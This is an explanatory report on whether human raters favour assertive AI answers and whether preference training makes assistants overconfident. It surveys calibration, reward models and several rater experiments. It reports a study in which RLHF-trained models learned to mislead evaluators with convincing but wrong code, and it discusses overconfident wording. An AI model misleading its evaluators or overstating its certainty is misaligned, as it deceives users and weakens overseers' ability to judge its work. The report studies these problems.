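# Do human raters prefer confident answers, and does that make AI assistants overconfident?

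## What is the claim, and how could a rater's taste reach a model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that generate text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train them on very large collections of text, then train them again to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of this later training, people known as raters, annotators or crowdworkers compare answers to the same request and choose the one they think is better. Some researchers suspect that raters favour answers that sound sure, and that training on their choices makes assistants sound surer than their accuracy warrants.

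The question "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" is enough to introduce most of the terms. The capital of this Pacific island state is Port Vila, and its second-largest city is Luganville. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used questions like this in their experiments for *Relying on the Unreliable*, and the six answers below follow their pattern.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | It's Port Vila. | It's Luganville. |
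| With a strengthener | I'm certain it's Port Vila. | I'm certain it's Luganville. |
| With a hedge | I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila. | I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville. |

Within each column the city stays the same and only the assertiveness changes. Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds, whether or not it is accurate. A strengthener is wording that signals certainty, and a hedge, which Zhou and colleagues call by the linguists' term "weakener", is wording that signals doubt. A plain statement such as "It's Luganville" contains neither, but it isn't necessarily neutral, because it gives the reader no warning. Only an experiment can show how sure readers take it to be. In longer answers assertiveness also depends on general tone, so some researchers ask people to score it on a scale instead of counting phrases.

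Assertiveness is easy to confuse with verbalized confidence, which is the confidence a model states in its answer, often as a number, as in "Luganville, 60% confident." The two can differ, since an assistant might write "I'm certain" and then give 70% when a user asks for a percentage. A third measure is the probability that the network itself assigns to an answer, which researchers can read from some models but users normally don't see. Accuracy is separate from all three and depends only on whether the answer is Port Vila.

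Overconfidence is confidence, stated or implied, that exceeds accuracy. Showing it requires a set of answers and a way to compare the confidence in them with the share that are correct. An assistant that says "I'm certain the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" has made a confident error, but if 99 of every 100 answers in which it says "I'm certain" are right, the phrase describes its record fairly and this answer is an exception.

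### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard definition for systems that sort inputs into classes. Of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same match should hold at every other level of confidence. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025), a model that gets four of ten answers right at a confidence of 0.7 is miscalibrated at that level, because it should get seven right.

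The most common summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence. For each bin the researcher takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

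Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about capitals. It states 90% confidence in five answers and gets three right, so its accuracy is 60% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. It states 60% confidence in the other five and gets four right, so its accuracy is 80% and the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

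This assistant is overconfident where it states 90% and underconfident where it states 60%, and both errors raise the ECE. A high ECE alone is therefore not evidence of overconfidence; one also has to check whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The result also depends on the bins. Five bins of equal width separate the two groups of answers, but two bins, divided at 50%, put all ten answers in the same bin. Average confidence is then 75%, accuracy is 70%, and the ECE falls to 0.05, because most of the overconfidence and underconfidence cancels out. A low ECE also does not imply that a model knows much. Pavlovic describes a classifier that labels every picture a cat with 0.7 confidence, in a collection where seven pictures in ten are of cats. Its ECE is zero, even though it cannot tell which pictures show cats.

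Confidence is harder to score when it is expressed in words than in numbers, because "I'm certain" and "maybe" don't correspond to fixed percentages. Researchers call the match between a model's wording and its accuracy linguistic calibration. They can measure it by asking people what probability a phrase conveys, or by checking how often answers with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" are wrong.

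### From a rater's choice to a model's training

Preference data are records of which answer a rater chose. Later work followed a method from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, ranked four to nine answers to each request, which yielded six to 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time, so the data contain considerable noise along with any tastes the raters shared. The raters' instructions also matter, and OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data. It asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

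Other developers collect finer judgements. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude. It runs from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Training still used only which answer the rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it or why. A rater who looked up Vanuatu's capital before choosing "I'm certain it's Port Vila" over "maybe it's Luganville" leaves the same record as one who chose it for its confident tone. Both answers may also be wrong, since the chosen one, as Lambert points out, is only better than the alternative shown.

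A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model that developers have modified to take a request and an answer and return one number, the reward. They train it on preference data so that the reward predicts which answer raters would choose.

The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

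P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. An answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% probability, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes no prediction. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of −log P over the recorded choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The value of −log P is 0.69 for a choice given 50% and 0.13 for a choice given 88%. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones, whatever features set them apart.

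One of those features could be tone. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters see two correct answers about the capital of Vanuatu and choose the one with the strengthener over the one with the hedge 73% of the time. The rewards that best fit these choices differ by one point, although both answers name Port Vila. Suppose also that few raters know the capital, so naming the right city adds only half a point, and that the two effects are additive. "I'm certain it's Luganville" then scores half a point more than "I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila", and the reward model predicts that raters will choose the wrong answer 62% of the time. Nothing in the formula prevents this. Lambert makes the general point in *Lecture 8* that a reward model compresses honesty, tone, format, length and many other qualities into a single number.

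In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. This limits how far it can drift into kinds of text where the reward model is no longer accurate, but optimization may still enlarge a small bias in the scores.

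Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for that answer and the frozen copy's, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. DPO usually rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so a taste for confidence in the data can reach the model under either method. The term "preference training" covers both methods.

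Preference training is only part of an assistant's later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which training rewards answers that pass an automatic check, for example in mathematics. In most of the popular public datasets for DPO and similar methods, another language model now rates the answers. A human taste for confidence could still reach the assistant if the rating model had picked it up earlier, but the path is longer and harder to trace.

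### The claim as three links

The idea that tone could mislead raters and then shape the model appears in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Raters look for shortcuts, they argue, because checking facts takes effort and judging fluency does not. A statement that an assistant conveys confidently as fact is then more likely to pass as true, and training on the resulting scores could raise assertiveness as a side effect. Spelled out in full, the claim has three links:

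1. Raters favour assertive answers beyond what accuracy justifies.
2. The reward signal, explicit or implicit, takes up that favour.
3. The trained model becomes more assertive than its accuracy warrants.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Raters might prefer confident answers, but the answers they compare might contain too few hedges for a reward model to learn that preference. A reward model might score hedges low, but the penalty on drift, or a later stage of training, might keep the assistant from sounding more confident. And an assistant might be overconfident for reasons unrelated to raters, so its tone alone is poor evidence of what they prefer.

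It is hard to test whether raters prefer confidence "beyond what accuracy justifies". If answers that sound sure are right more often, raters who cannot check them do well to treat tone as evidence. Finding that raters choose more assertive answers would then not show much about whether that preference exists. The cleanest test keeps the content fixed and varies only the wording, as in the columns of the table above. It should include plain statements, with neither strengtheners nor hedges, because comparing "I'm certain" with "maybe" cannot show whether raters like strengtheners, dislike hedges, or both.

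To study longer, more natural answers, Hosking and colleagues gave language models a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors in them, and a third judged how assertive they were. An instruction to be cautious may also change what a model asserts, and therefore how many errors it makes, so the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. If the gap between the raters' error marks and these checks is wider for assertive answers, raters are missing errors because of the tone or something that accompanies it.

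Existing preference data offer a third kind of evidence. Zhou and colleagues counted strengtheners and hedges in the chosen and rejected answers of several public datasets. Unlike laboratory experiments, these counts describe data that developers train on. They are weaker evidence of cause, since a hedged answer may have been rejected for being vague or unhelpful.

Testing the reward signal is simpler where the reward model is public. A researcher can submit the same answer with different openings and compare the scores. Zhou and colleagues paired questions about capitals with only an opening, such as "I think it's", so that no city could affect the result. For a model trained with DPO, the implicit reward can be calculated from the probabilities that the trained model and its reference model assign to an answer. Lower scores for hedges would show that the signal is biased, but not that raters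 caused the bias. To test that, a researcher could train reward models on data with and without the raters' preference for confident answers and compare how they score hedges. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial assistants because, as Lambert notes, the path from labelling instructions through data to behaviour remains largely unaudited.

Testing the last link requires comparing the same model before and after preference training, on the same questions, and measuring both confidence and accuracy, because a model that becomes more assertive and correspondingly more accurate has not become overconfident. Comparing a raw language model with a finished assistant mixes the effect of preference training with that of earlier instruction tuning. For some model families, such as Meta's LLaMA-2, Zhou and colleagues had only those two versions to compare. Stronger evidence would come from training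 two copies of one model identically except for their preference data, leaving the raters' preference for assertive answers in one dataset and balancing it out in the other.

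## Do raters miss more errors when an answer sounds sure?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, who gave language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Raters marked factual errors in fewer of the authoritative answers, although the researchers' own checks found errors in more of them. However, the instructions changed more than the tone. In a small later test where raters could see the correct answer, tone made almost no difference.

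### The hidden-instruction experiment

The five models were two versions of Cohere's Command, plus Falcon, MPT and Llama 2. They answered "how to" questions, wrote product descriptions from specifications and summarized news articles. One hidden instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they didn't know the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew it very well. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline condition had no style instruction. These conditions produced 1,500 answers, or about 300 per condition.

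The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Those who marked errors could not also score quality or assertiveness. They saw two answers at a time and checked each for seven kinds of error. For factual errors, they were told to consult Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on both answers, which leaves little time for looking things up. Several raters judged each answer and the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one of them noticed could be left out of the results.

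Changing an answer's wording doesn't always change how confident it seems to readers. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated medical advice from chatbots as confident even when the wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." The hidden instructions did have the intended effect, because a separate group of raters scored the authoritative answers as more assertive than the cautious ones.

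The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table compares their findings on factual errors with the raters', leaving out answers where the model refused the request.

| Answers | Raters marked an error | Researchers marked an error | Raters' rate ÷ researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

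The last column compares two rates and does not show how many errors the raters caught. Raters can mark a correct answer as wrong, so anywhere from none to all of the cautious answers they marked wrong might be ones the researchers also marked wrong.

The researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers than in the baseline ones, while the raters marked fewer. The gap between their rates grew by 6.4 percentage points, from 16.0 to 22.4, with 4.3 points due to the additional errors the researchers found and only 2.1 to the drop in raters' marks. Hosking and colleagues use this gap as their measure of bias, but it would have widened even if raters had marked the same share of answers in both conditions. The better evidence is that the raters' marks moved in the opposite direction from the researchers'. If the ratio of raters' marks to researchers' had stayed at its baseline level,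 raters would have marked 5.2% of the authoritative answers instead of 2.2%, and 2.6% of the cautious ones instead of 7.1%.

Instructions to use simple or complex language did not have this effect. With simple language, raters marked errors in 5.1% of answers and the researchers marked them in 25.0%, so the raters' rate was 20% of the researchers'. With complex language, the rates were 4.4% and 18.6%, a ratio of 24%. Both ratios are close to the baseline's 21%.

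Tone did affect how often raters caught other kinds of error. One is inconsistency, where an answer misstates something in the request, such as a detail of the news article it summarizes. Raters found these errors 58% as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, 33% as often at baseline and 13% as often in authoritative answers. Repetition followed part of this pattern. At baseline, the researchers found it in 5.1% of answers and the raters in 3.2%, but in authoritative answers the researchers found it in 10.5% and the raters in only 1.2%. Readers can see for themselves that a list repeats itself, so trust in a confident source wouldn't explain why raters missed it. They may have formed a good general impression of authoritative answers and read them less critically.

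### Other explanations for the result

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. Even without a label, they could often have told from an answer's tone which instruction produced it. Their sample is also small. Excluding refusals, the published percentages correspond to errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers, 12 of 59 baseline answers and 14 of 57 authoritative ones. The difference between cautious and authoritative answers is 12 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval runs from −3 to +27, so it is uncertain whether the authoritative answers really contained more errors.

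The raters' percentages appear to cover all the answers, not just the checked sample, so they are more reliable. If the true error rate was the pooled figure of 19.5% in all three conditions, the raters' rate would be 36% of the true rate for cautious answers, 22% at baseline and 11% for authoritative answers. So even if actual errors did not rise as answers sounded surer, raters still marked fewer of them.

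A harder problem is that the instructions changed what the answers claimed. When a user asked the larger version of Command how to make sloe gin, it wrote under the cautious instruction that it didn't know much about the subject, and explained ordinary gin instead. It gave a recipe with quantities under the authoritative instruction. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Length and completeness could themselves affect raters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, features that let errors go unnoticed.

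The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The main results exclude refusals, so the cautious answers cover only requests the models attempted, which may have been easier. Including the refusals did not change the conclusions much.

To judge assertiveness, raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, under the label "Persuasiveness". A rater who believed an answer could therefore score it highly even if its tone was neutral. This doesn't affect the table, which groups answers by the hidden instruction, not by these scores. But it weakens another finding, that answers with higher assertiveness scores received fewer error marks regardless of the instruction. Raters also find an answer less persuasive when they notice a mistake in it.

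An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that the error marks may not measure only errors. To test whether raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer less true and the form told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and let it influence each separate judgement. If so, some marks on cautious answers may reflect a poor impression rather than an error the rater found, and the 57% in the table would overstate how well raters checked those answers.

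### When raters have the correct answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether expressions of doubt (hedges) or certainty (strengtheners) sway AI models that grade answers, and includes a small test with people. The researchers worded AI answers to 100 factual questions in three ways: plain, with a strengthener and with a hedge. Nine proficient English speakers, three for each wording, judged whether the answers were correct. They could see the correct answer and were asked not to search for anything. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and those with strengtheners, and 87.0% for hedged answers.

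The researchers conclude that people, unlike most of the AI judges they tested, attend to correctness and are unaffected by such wording. A test with nine people is too small to support so firm a conclusion. Each percentage comes from 300 judgements, so the difference between 87.3% and 87.0% is a single judgement, but the test was also poorly suited to detecting a real effect. About 85% of the answers in the full benchmark are correct, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about 15 wrong ones, and a person who accepted every answer would score about 85%. If strengtheners had led each rater to accept one more wrong answer, accuracy would have fallen by only one point. Hedges might also have led raters to reject more answers, both right and wrong, and these changes would partly cancel out in the overall figure. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was lowest for hedged answers,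 at 0.68 against 0.79 for plain statements, although different people judged each wording.

The contrast between the two experiments suggests that tone matters mainly when answers are hard to check. With the correct answer on screen, a rater only has to compare a name or a date. A rater judging an unfamiliar recipe would have to search for each claim, and so would be more tempted to rely on tone. But the experiments also differed in how much text they changed, since EMBER added one phrase to an answer while the hidden instructions reshaped whole texts. A cleaner test would keep the answers the same and vary only the effort needed to check them.

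The inconsistency results don't fit a simple version of this explanation. Raters had the news article and could check a summary without searching, yet they still marked fewer inconsistencies in authoritative answers. But careful reading also takes effort, and raters may do less of it to save effort.

Tests with planted errors show that some raters do little checking. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had 377 crowdworkers compare answers to questions that needed no special expertise. Some answers contained several major errors, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. Correct answers of about 100 words scored 1091, and answers of the same length with several major errors scored 1025. This implies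 that crowdworkers would favour the correct answer about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Twenty raters with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country did better. Their ratings for the same two kinds of answer were 1162 and 892, which implies they would favour the correct one about 83% of the time. They took about two minutes over each comparison, whereas the crowdworkers could submit a choice after 20 seconds. Wu and Aji did not vary assertiveness, so their results don't show that tone misled anyone. But if major errors barely affect a crowdworker's choice, tone and other surface features can influence it more.

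Making answers easier to check can help if people see the evidence itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages a search tool had retrieved from it, or an AI explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They also worked faster with the explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate.

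Tone may also affect whether people check an answer at all. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer themselves. The EMBER test did not measure this effect because participants were asked not to search for the facts.

### How raters read

Raters also miss an error if they never read the sentence that contains it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read while they chose the more helpful of two AI answers. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it, which let the researchers estimate the time spent on each word. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a public preference dataset.

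The raters often stopped reading before the end of an answer. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, concentrated near the end. They could miss an error there whatever the answer's tone, and they could also miss a hedge such as "but I'm not sure" at the end of a sentence. It may also be reasonable to stop reading an answer that is clearly worse. Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same proportion of the words as those who disagreed, so skimming did not visibly make their choices less consistent.

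In 54% of trials, raters returned to a section they had already read. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to the chosen answer last. de Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final confirmation before submitting, though raters could also have been looking for faults. The study did not measure tone or whether raters caught errors, so it cannot show whether they read assertive answers less carefully. Raters also had to reveal the text with a mouse, which is slower and less natural than ordinary reading.

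### Later experiments

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test, and it varies the tone of each explanation while keeping the content nearly fixed. The researchers asked 800 people to each read one explanation of an AI model's judgement on whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. They left some explanations sound and introduced errors into others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then assigned each explanation a tone at random by changing individual words. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions used "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

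When asked whether an explanation contained a factual or logical error, participants reported one in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Adjusted for the kind of error and the scenario, the odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one. Since the content hardly changed, this is better evidence about tone than the hidden instructions provide. However, the neutral versions contained mild hedges such as "likely" and "suggests", so they were not plain statements as this report uses the term.

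These percentages also seem to include sound explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Their average is 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may therefore have led participants to raise fewer false alarms as well as miss some errors. But Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on explanations with a missing step, so some of the effect does concern real errors. Missing steps were also the hardest errors to notice. Participants reported an error in 39% of those explanations, compared with 69% of those with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details. This fits the idea that tone matters more when an error is hard to find.

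In this experiment, as in the mismatched-answer check, participants' impressions of an answer also affected whether they reported errors in it. They reported an error in 4% of sound explanations when the model's moral verdict matched the benchmark's label, and in 27% when it did not. Disagreement with the verdict apparently made some people fault the reasoning. Tone had no clear effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. These findings about moral judgements of images may also not apply to factual answers, which a reader can usually check against a source.

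Raters can also make more mistakes when a model has learned from their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators misjudged 31.3% of programming answers before the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and 45.7% afterwards. The models' answers became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. This comparison does not isolate the effect of tone, since training could also have changed the answers' structure and arguments.

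Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether hedges can draw attention to errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, they showed 210 people recordings of an AI system placing puzzle pieces according to a person's instructions. When participants had only the system's usual message and could not see the board, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of each piece to the messages, and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of right ones.

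In that condition, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the hedges on those. When they instead placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The cautious instruction in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues was no better targeted, since it applied to right and wrong answers alike. Raters could therefore have marked errors more often in cautious answers because they were more suspicious in general, without being any better at telling which answers were wrong.

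## Do raters reward confidence, or punish doubt?

A rater can miss an error in an answer without preferring that answer. Preference data record only the rater's overall choice, which tone could affect in two ways. Raters might favour strengtheners, which would teach a model to write "I'm certain" more often, or they might mark down hedges, which would teach it to drop "maybe" and leave a plain statement. Either would help answers that sound sure. Public preference data fit the second explanation somewhat better, but the penalty on hedges is small, and hedged answers often have other faults.

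### Overall quality scores

In the hidden-instruction experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters scored the overall quality of answers from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), using whatever criteria they thought important. Answers that a separate group found more assertive tended to get higher quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between complex language and quality scores was 0.53.

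The correlation does not show that tone raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues ask whether assertive answers are generally better, or whether good answers seem more assertive. The second explanation is plausible because the assertiveness scores also covered persuasiveness, and a useful answer is more persuasive than an admission of ignorance. The hidden instructions could also have produced the correlation by changing tone and content together.

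Average scores under each instruction suggest that raters punish doubt. Authoritative answers scored only slightly above the baseline, while cautious answers scored worst. But the cautious instruction also produced about 20 more refusals per 100 answers. If each refusal lowered an answer's score by one point, the extra refusals alone would lower the average by 0.2. Hosking and colleagues don't say whether the correlation includes refusals.

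The link between assertiveness and quality also varied by model. The larger version of Command had the highest average quality score, 3.72, but sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same level of quality. Raters can evidently like answers that don't sound especially sure. The paper concludes that raters prefer more assertive outputs, which is a stronger claim than it makes when discussing cause and effect.

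In an earlier experiment in the same paper, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other kind of error. Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts from four models and from human writers, without giving any instructions about tone. One group of raters marked ten kinds of error, and another scored overall quality. The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which estimated how much the quality score would be expected to drop when each kind of error was present and set the least useful estimates to zero. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request also lowered the score, but by much less than refusals.

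The weight on factual errors may be small because raters don't care much about facts, or because they don't notice when facts are wrong. Raters also marked factual errors less reliably than refusals, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 against 0.94, and noisy marks tend to shrink a regression weight. Noticing does seem to matter, because when raters had first checked an answer for errors, their own quality scores followed almost every kind of error more closely. Whatever the reason for the small weight, an assistant trained on these ratings loses more, on average, by declining a reasonable request than by answering it with a factual error.

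### Hedges and strengtheners in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same preference in data that developers use for training. They counted strengtheners and hedges in four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers, its comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Judging by its name, the last dataset may include choices that people didn't make. Zhou and colleagues expected more strengtheners in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones, but found slightly fewer.

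| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so these shares also show how often raters chose texts with each kind of wording. They chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge and 48% of those that contained a strengthener. Both figures would be 50% if wording had no connection with their choices.

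Direct comparisons between kinds of wording gave similar results. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Even if these are percentage points, a nine-point gap only means that raters chose one kind of text 54.5% of the time and the other 45.5%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have no bias towards certainty but do have one against uncertainty. The data support the first half well, but the second half is less secure, because raters preferred plain texts to texts with strengtheners by as much as they preferred them to texts with hedges. Only the direct comparison between strengtheners and hedges shows a bias against hedges in particular, and such pairs must be rare. If the two kinds of wording occurred independently, only about three pairs in 1,000 would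 compare one with the other. In the abstract, they write that "humans are biased against texts with uncertainty", which suggests a larger and clearer effect than these counts show.

The finding still matters because plain statements did best, and readers treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 25 people, who each saw 106 difficult questions about capitals. They saw only the opening of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening contained a strengthener or was plain. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

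A model that learns to replace "maybe it's Luganville" with "it's Luganville" will sound much surer to its users, even though it hasn't added a strengthener such as "I'm certain". Raters can therefore favour answers that sound certain just by choosing against hedged ones, even if they don't like strengtheners.

### Newer tools and more datasets

Lists of phrases catch only some expressions of doubt. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to find how the answers in a pair differ. The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature based on example pairs, and the researchers discard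 descriptions that don't fit other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the rater's choice, adjusting for differences in length.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, and the table lists features related to confidence or doubt in six of them, as they describe those features. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which Zhou and colleagues also used. Arena contains votes from a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people discussed values with AI models, and PRISM concentrates on controversial topics. The Reddit data compare comments by their upvotes, and PKU-SafeRLHF was built for safety training. Each effect is an answer's predicted win rate when it shows more of the feature than the other answer, minus its predicted win rate when it shows less. An effect of −14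 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time, and the other answer about 57%.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
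| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedged, tentative wording | +3 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

The seventh dataset, a mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models, has no feature specifically for hedging. Answers in which the model referred to being an AI and to its abilities or limits did badly in this dataset, at −20 points.

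Several of the larger penalties apply to features that combine doubt with a failure to answer. Where the feature is mainly tentative wording or conditional advice, as in PKU-SafeRLHF and Community Alignment, the penalty disappears. The exception is Arena, where voters penalized "noncommittal framing", which includes disclaimers and hypotheticals as well as evasion. But Movva and colleagues estimate each feature's effect separately and adjust only for length, so some of the −21 effect may be due to the refusals that Arena voters strongly dislike. In PRISM, raters marked down both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion. On controversial subjects, they seem to want a balanced answer with some substance, which is hard to call a preference for confidence.

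These results also provide little evidence about factual questions. Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. That leaves few questions like the one about Vanuatu's capital, where a hedge can be right or wrong. The 32 features also predict choices much better in some datasets than in others. In Arena they achieve 93% of a reward model's improvement over chance, but in HH-RLHF only 30%, so they don't capture most of what drives those raters' choices.

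Movva and colleagues stress that all these effects are correlations. They are less careful when they write that the penalty in HH-RLHF supports earlier findings that training on this dataset increases overconfidence. They cite Zhou and colleagues, who counted phrases in the dataset but did not train a language model on it.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a predefined list of 40 traits. For each pair of answers, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) judges which one shows more of a trait, or that neither does. The researchers then compare these judgements with people's choices. Their measure, strength, is in effect the share of pairs where people chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share where they chose the other one. Pairs whose answers don't differ on the trait count as zero.

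The table gives the strength of two traits in Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, which includes choices by both experts and non-experts. The percentages in brackets are rough win rates among pairs that differ on the trait, calculated from the published figures.

| Trait | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | +0.10 (62%) | +0.10 (61%) | +0.06 (64%) |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | −0.01 (49%) | +0.01 (54%) |

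For Arena, the 41% for admitted uncertainty is close to the roughly 40% that Movva and colleagues' estimate implies for noncommittal framing. In the other two datasets, admitting uncertainty makes almost no difference.

The first row seems to show that raters reward confidence, contrary to the phrase counts. But "more confident" is relative, and a plain statement is more confident than a hedge, so we can't tell from this trait whether raters like strengtheners or dislike hedges. A dislike of hedges is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because answers that admit uncertainty would then lose in PRISM and MultiPref too. The judge's confidence labels probably also reflect other qualities. In Arena, the answers it labelled more confident also tended to be the ones it labelled longer, better structured and more accurate, and Findeis and colleagues don't adjust for any of these.

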